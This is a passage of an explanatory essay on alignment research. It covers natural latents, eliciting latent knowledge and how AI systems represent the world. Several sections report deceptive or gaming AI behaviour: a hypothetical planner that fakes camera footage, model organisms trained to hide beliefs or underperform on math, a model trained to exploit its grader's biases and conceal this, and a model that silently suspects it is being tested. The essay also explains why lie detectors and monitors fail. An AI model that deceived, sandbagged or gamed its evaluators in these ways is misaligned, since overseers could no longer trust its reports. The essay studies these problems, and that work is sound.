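The Telephone Theorem does not settle whether two minds' latent variables will match. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach that question with two conditions on a latent variable Λ and a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observable alone is enough to work out Λ.

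A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ. The redundancy error is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains given Xᵢ.

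Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that both divide the environment into the same two observables, X₁ and X₂, that they agree on the distribution P(X₁, X₂), and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. The latents may otherwise be completely different. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if her latent is also redundant.

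To see that redundancy is enough:

1. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Bob agrees with her about the observables, so these two quantities are always equal in Bob's model too.
2. Fix a value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. If each were "yes" with probability p, they would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 only when p is 0 or 1.
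4. Each value of Bob's latent therefore leaves a single possible value for Alice's, which makes hers a function of his.

For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because once X₁ is known, it can't vary with X₂. The guarantee then makes Alice's latent a function of X₁. Bob could equally well have used X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ and therefore satisfies redundancy.

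In alignment, Alice would be the human and Bob the AI. The human's concept has to meet both conditions, while the AI's latents only have to meet the mediation condition. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other.

A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It also determines every other redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell take this as a reason to expect world models to converge. A system that can pass on only limited information should tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must not depend on any single input should track what many inputs have in common. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove that learning works this way.

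### A coin and an unreliable copy

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, which she considers equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. After seeing only the second batch, an observer has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only for the 6% or so of biases closest to one half, where the uncertainty is up to one bit.

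The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful proof reduces this bound to 0.058 bits. Carol's median is not itself a natural latent, because even if heads won both times, 900 heads in one batch would still predict roughly 900 in the other.

Some pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. One example is a fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Redundancy requires f₁(bit) = f₂(copy) in every case that can occur. All four combinations of 0 and 1 can occur, so the latent must be a constant, which does not explain why the bit and the copy usually match. The table gives the errors, in bits, for some candidate latents.

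| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty left after seeing the bit | Uncertainty left after seeing the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| The bit | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| The copy | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |
| A hidden source that both reproduce, each with 5.3% errors | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

If Alice uses the bit and Bob uses the copy, both satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but any translation between them is wrong at least 10% of the time. If the copy were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the 0.469 in the table would fall to 0.011, and the bit would be close to natural.

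### Objections to the mathematics

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work, and Soares published a shorter one. All four reviewers objected that the theorems of the time held only in an infinite limit. A turning gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but has no detectable effect in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance leaves out most of what people have concepts for. Soares found that a related result needed infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth accepted the point and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected.

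Natural latents largely resolve this complaint, because two observables are enough, the proofs are complete, and the error bounds are explicit. They do not resolve Soares's other objection. One of the earlier theorems assumed that a small summary of the data exists, and Soares thought the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. The 2025 theorem gives the consequences of having a natural latent, but it cannot establish that natural latents are common in the world.

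This is a difficulty for many ordinary concepts. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. It is more redundant over larger pieces, since even a scrap of tissue contains DNA. But a precisely built machine may have no small part that reveals what the whole machine is doing.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a box, so either one's position is enough to determine the side. A physicist could just as well describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them. The distance carries no information about the side, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favors some divisions over others. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often use midpoints. The 2025 theorem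 assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division. *Abstractions are not Natural* belongs to a wider debate about whether abstractions depend on the observer.

Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell identified a weakness when the predictions are only approximately the same. In an invented example, Alice expects two unrelated files, each of a billion random bits. Bob expects the same, except for a one-in-a-million chance that one file is a copy of the other. The probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most one in a million. Alice's natural latent is a constant, because she expects no correlation between the files. Bob's is the files' shared contents whenever one is a copy, and it carries about 1,000 bits on average, none of which can be recovered from Alice's constant.

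Even when every premise holds, the translation may be impossible to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, yet nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that no computer could evaluate in practice. Bob's latent may also be his whole world model. The theorem would then guarantee only that the number of diamonds is *some* function of an enormous simulation, which would leave the diamond maximizer's programmers no better off than before.

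### Faked camera footage

Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to ARC's SmartVault, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the pictures from two cameras. Suppose the diamond is in the room 90% of the time, a thief has taken it in plain view 9% of the time, and a thief has taken it and fooled both cameras with a perfect fake 1% of the time.

"What the cameras show" is an exact natural latent here, because either picture reveals it and the two pictures are independent given it. "The diamond is in the room" narrowly fails both conditions. When a picture shows a diamond, there is still a 1 in 91 chance that the diamond is gone, which gives a redundancy error of 0.08 bits. When the diamond is gone, the two pictures still match each other, which gives a mediation error of 0.05 bits.

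Both errors are small only because fakes are rare. A planner that searches for good-looking footage could make fakes common, and if half of all pictures of a diamond were fakes, a picture would be no evidence of whether the diamond was there. The appearance therefore satisfies the conditions better than the diamond does, and a human simulator reports the appearance.

Other observables would give a different answer. If the fake affects neither the weight on the diamond's stand nor a jeweler's later inspection, the diamond's presence is a natural latent over those two observables. But this requires sensors that the AI cannot fool, and ARC wanted to avoid relying on such sensors.

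### Concepts that depend on the mind

A commenter on the 2025 version of *The Plan* accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts that depend on a particular mind's architecture. For example, love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI. Soares guessed more broadly that a definition of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows will include a great many other concepts, and that a mind's training and objectives will determine which ones it uses.

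Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a partial reply. Trees are also a messy product of evolution, but "tree" is still a natural abstraction. Observing one human also reveals a lot about others, and values are part of what people have in common. An AI can notice that two audiences laugh at the same lines without finding them funny itself, and "funny" may be the simplest variable that explains why they laugh.

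This reply works best for predicting people as they are now. The commenter's deeper worry is how human values would develop as people learned more and reflected on them. An AI can observe what people laugh at today, but it has no comparable observations of what they would value after long reflection.

### Whether ordinary training would be enough

If an AI learns the right concepts, developers might only need to reward good behavior and fix problems as they appear. In 2020 Wentworth gave this approach about a 10% chance of working. He estimated a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that further training uses it. The 2023 version of *The Plan* repeats the 10% figure. Wentworth expects the natural abstraction part to hold and considers the reward part the problem.

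Raters make predictable mistakes, and a network trained on their ratings scores better if it reproduces those mistakes. The same problem favors a human simulator in ELK. "What raters approve of" could be just as natural a concept as "what people value". If the mistakes were random, the network could not learn to predict them and would gain nothing by modeling the raters. Wentworth's optimistic case therefore needs ratings that are good enough to point toward human values but too noisy for the network to learn how the raters arrive at them. Wentworth concedes that such ratings may not exist.

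### Wentworth's plan and what remains unsolved

Wentworth would prefer to find a suitable concept inside the AI and make it the target of the AI's own search for plans, which he calls retargeting the search. Another commenter on the 2025 plan doubts that minds have a single place to insert a goal, arguing that, at least in people, values are spread across habits, drives and principles, so the unedited parts would work against a change to any one of them. A third commenter replies that people can plan for goals they do not hold almost as well as for their own, so their planning ability must be fairly easy to redirect. The critic accepts this for a few minutes of work on a math problem but doubts that such a change would last for years.

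Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and lists several problems they leave open. They help identify which information a mind should pass around, but not what form to store it in. For example, they might show that pressure, volume and temperature belong in a theory of gases without supplying the law that relates them. There is also no general way to generate a realistic sample of the details from a summary.

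Wentworth thinks it is even less clear how networks store what they learn. He hopes that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, will help. A commenter objects that this theory describes a learner that can compare every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves in small steps. Training is very unlikely to produce a mechanism with 1,000 interlocking parts all at once, but it might build one from pieces of 50 parts if each piece is useful by itself. Two networks could then learn different things from the same world because their training followed different steps. Wentworth proposes testing this by training networks of several designs on data from real physical systems and checking whether they represent the same things.

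## What experiments on trained models show

Ontology identification, ELK and the natural abstraction hypothesis all concern AIs with world models, and a system that acts out of habit might not have one.

### Whether general agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that habit is not enough for an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, a route from every state to every other, and fixed probabilities for the results of each action. The agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with

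|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot will attempt a jump 100 times. It can meet its goal in two ways: press the left button and then land at most k jumps, or press the right button and then land more than k. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. If each jump has a 30% chance of success, the robot switches from right to left when k reaches about 30, so an observer can work out that chance from its button presses alone.

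With δ = 0.1, the bound puts the estimate within 0.07 of the true probability of 0.3 for 101 subgoals, and within 0.007 for 10,001. The relative error can be larger for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the bound at 101 subgoals is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a fairly general agent need not know how common a perfect fake is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities at all.

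They tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, to environments the agent cannot fully observe, and to agents that can achieve a smaller set of goals.

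These theorems support the assumption that capable agents have world models, but they do not solve ontology identification. The experimenter must write each goal in terms of states they can already name, and the method recovers probabilities for those states. It does not reveal which variables the agent uses or show that the agent uses these probabilities to plan.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

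In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which variables a network had learned. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it to predict gravitational force, which is a simple function of masses and distance. A network that had learned the mechanics should have needed only a little more training, but after receiving 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, this one predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five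 different formulas, all wrong, and in some of them the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

In their tests with the board game Othello, networks trained to predict moves often made mistakes when they later had to reproduce the board, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A world model may therefore lack a distinction that people care about because the training task did not require it.

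*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had split each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used *probes*, small models trained to read information from a network's activations. The table shows how well the probes could read two kinds of quantity, measured by R².

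| Past positions the network can see | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented force, as Newton did, when it was given only a short stretch of the orbit at a time, but with a longer stretch it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. Wentworth's theory favors variables like the ellipse, which stays the same and can be recovered from any long enough stretch of the orbit. But the theory does not explain why a network given a shorter stretch would represent force more precisely. The experiment also used a simplified version of the original task, and probes find only the quantities that researchers think to look for.

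The results of Richens and Vafa are compatible because the two papers use "world model" in different senses. Richens and colleagues mean anything that predicts the next state, which the orbit network does extremely well. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network organizes its predictions around the variables in a physicist's theory. A direct translator would have to work with whatever variables the network uses, and the experiments don't show that these will be the familiar ones.

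### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

In an early experiment on ELK, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still recover the right answer from the models' activations.

Experiments on eliciting latent knowledge need a model that believes one thing and says another. But a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief about the sky's color. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw. It found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

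Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms, using seven designs and two closely related 27-billion-parameter models. Organisms of one design assume that the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. Those of another deliberately do badly on math questions in English. Each organism mentions its secret in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then denies it in the answer. The researchers discarded all responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

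They also tested whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks, such as French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the gender organisms used the expected gender 60% of the time with the older base model and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new math questions, the math organisms reasoned about underperforming.

For comparison, the researchers told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they could answer correctly. They tested four detectors:

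- A judge, which is another language model, reads the chain of thought and the answer.
- The Apollo probe reads the model's activations while it writes the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?"
- The Unrelated Questions detector asks 50 other yes-or-no questions and looks at the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".

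All four worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but the last three did much worse on the trained organisms. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
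|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought, which the judge reads. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 suggests that it still tends to rank lies above honest answers, and that much of its poor performance comes from the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text.

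The detectors failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to give an ordinary model the gender secret, Apollo and Unrelated Questions still did poorly, so they seem unsuited to this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the extra training caused its drop.

ARC feared that a reporter trained on cases people can label would fail on others, and these detectors did fail on new cases. But the setting was easier than ARC's, because the secrets were simple facts that the models wrote out in their reasoning, and nobody had trained the models to evade the detectors. The failures do not show that the detectors were human simulators or that better ones are impossible. Researchers can verify a hidden belief only if they already have some way to detect it, so no experiment of this kind can test a detector on beliefs that no method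 can reveal.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot justify 95% confidence in a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal". They think detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers a question that someone chose in advance. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe activations in ordinary English. One language model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the *reconstructor*, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared error

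‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The trained autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variation between activations, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0% and perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

A text can allow good reconstruction without being true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs. The reconstructor would learn to reverse the swap, so the training error would be the same as for honest descriptions and, as with ARC's two reporters, could not distinguish an honest answer from a dishonest one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly.

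Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make such codes less likely by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalizing the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. They also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction. This is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but the test would miss a code that changes what the words refer to, such as consistently swapping "cat" and "dog", because the swap would survive translation.

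The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested two ways of training autoencoders to be more faithful, and neither worked. One removed information that a probe could previously read. The other raised the score by changing which sentences counted toward it.

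There is better evidence that the descriptions contain some information about what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched them for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. They also found them in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The signs became less frequent when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more frequent when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested.

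Another test used a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had already trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor with an autoencoder could discover this behavior without access to the training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it might have drawn on what it had already learned about the biases as well as on the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports earlier findings that verbalizers often state their own knowledge and that publicly released autoencoders largely summarize the input. A summary of the input would not solve ELK, because it leaves out anything the model knows that people can't already see.

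In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge and catch fabricated results. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse. Giving the autoencoder activations from several layers and positions, along with other changes, improved performance and reduced false claims.

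### Training for a stricter evaluator

Another approach tries to change what the model says instead of working with its activations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator and its weaknesses. After training, they tell the model that it is being judged by a better evaluator that did not appear in training, and test whether the model's behavior improves.

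In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. The model trained on examples labeled with values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and was then tested with a label for s = 0. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers in the test, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The effect did not appear in three of the nine training runs.

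This does test generalization to stricter oversight, but the change from training is small. Whenever s was below 1, the model already got more reward for rejecting a wrong answer, so training rewarded honesty in many cases. In ARC's hard cases, no evaluator in training can reward the model for reporting a theft that people cannot detect.

The other experiment comes closer, because all of its training data were biased. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles labeled with one of four partisan viewpoints, then asked for articles under the new label "UNBIASED". The share of even-handed responses was 64.8%, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. It was 82.0% before the biased training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the drop. The model may have learned what even-handed writing looks like from its earlier training on human text. Human text has no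 examples of an evaluator that sees more than any human, and a model might interpret a label for one as "a very careful person" and simulate that person instead.

### Whether networks converge

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. To compare a vision network with a language model, they gave one a set of pictures and the other the matching captions. For each picture, they found the k others with the most similar activations, did the same for its caption, and measured the fraction of neighbors the two lists shared. If k is 5 and the lists share three neighbors, the score is 0.6. More capable models tended to score higher.

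*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores in two ways. On some measures that compare the whole arrangement of activations, even unrelated networks score above zero, and their scores rise with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match (144 for two 12-layer networks, 2,304 for two 48-layer networks).

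To correct for similarity that arises by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce. The trend toward convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart those neighbors are.

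The surviving result is the strongest support for convergence, because it held up under a test designed to remove false similarity. The negative result is less secure, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend in the whole arrangement. Convergence of that kind therefore remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to.

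Even perfect agreement about neighbors would not establish Wentworth's hypothesis. Two networks could both place apricots next to peaches without having a variable for either. They could also both place a real apricot next to a wax one, which would not help an AI that has to tell them apart. None of these similarity scores measures whether a shared variable is a natural latent.

### The effect of shared data

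Networks may also agree because they learn from the same human-made material. People choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, so a vision network and a language model can both learn human concepts from those choices. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about a mind that learned from something else.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity of trained language models to shared data and architecture. On a common measure of how similar networks' representations are overall, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so by this measure training made them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, is inflated, which may account for part of the untrained networks' score. But the comparison shows that a high raw score is not evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

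*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that words on related topics clustered reliably in three of four language models, but true synonyms did so in only one. Words on the same topic often appear together in text, so shared data seems to explain this pattern better than shared meaning does. The study leaves open which explanation is right, and four models are too few to settle it.

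The objection weakens the claim about minds in general more than the hope of finding human concepts in a particular AI. A language model that learned "diamond" from human writing may have a usable concept of a diamond whether or not an alien would share it. This is less reassuring if the AI goes on to learn mainly from trial and error or raw sensor data, because it may then develop variables that no human text describes.

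A better test would compare networks trained on data that people did not select or describe. The orbit experiments are a small example. In them, changing how much of the past a network could see changed which variables it represented best. Most other work has used pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions, although a planner would depend on that kind of model.
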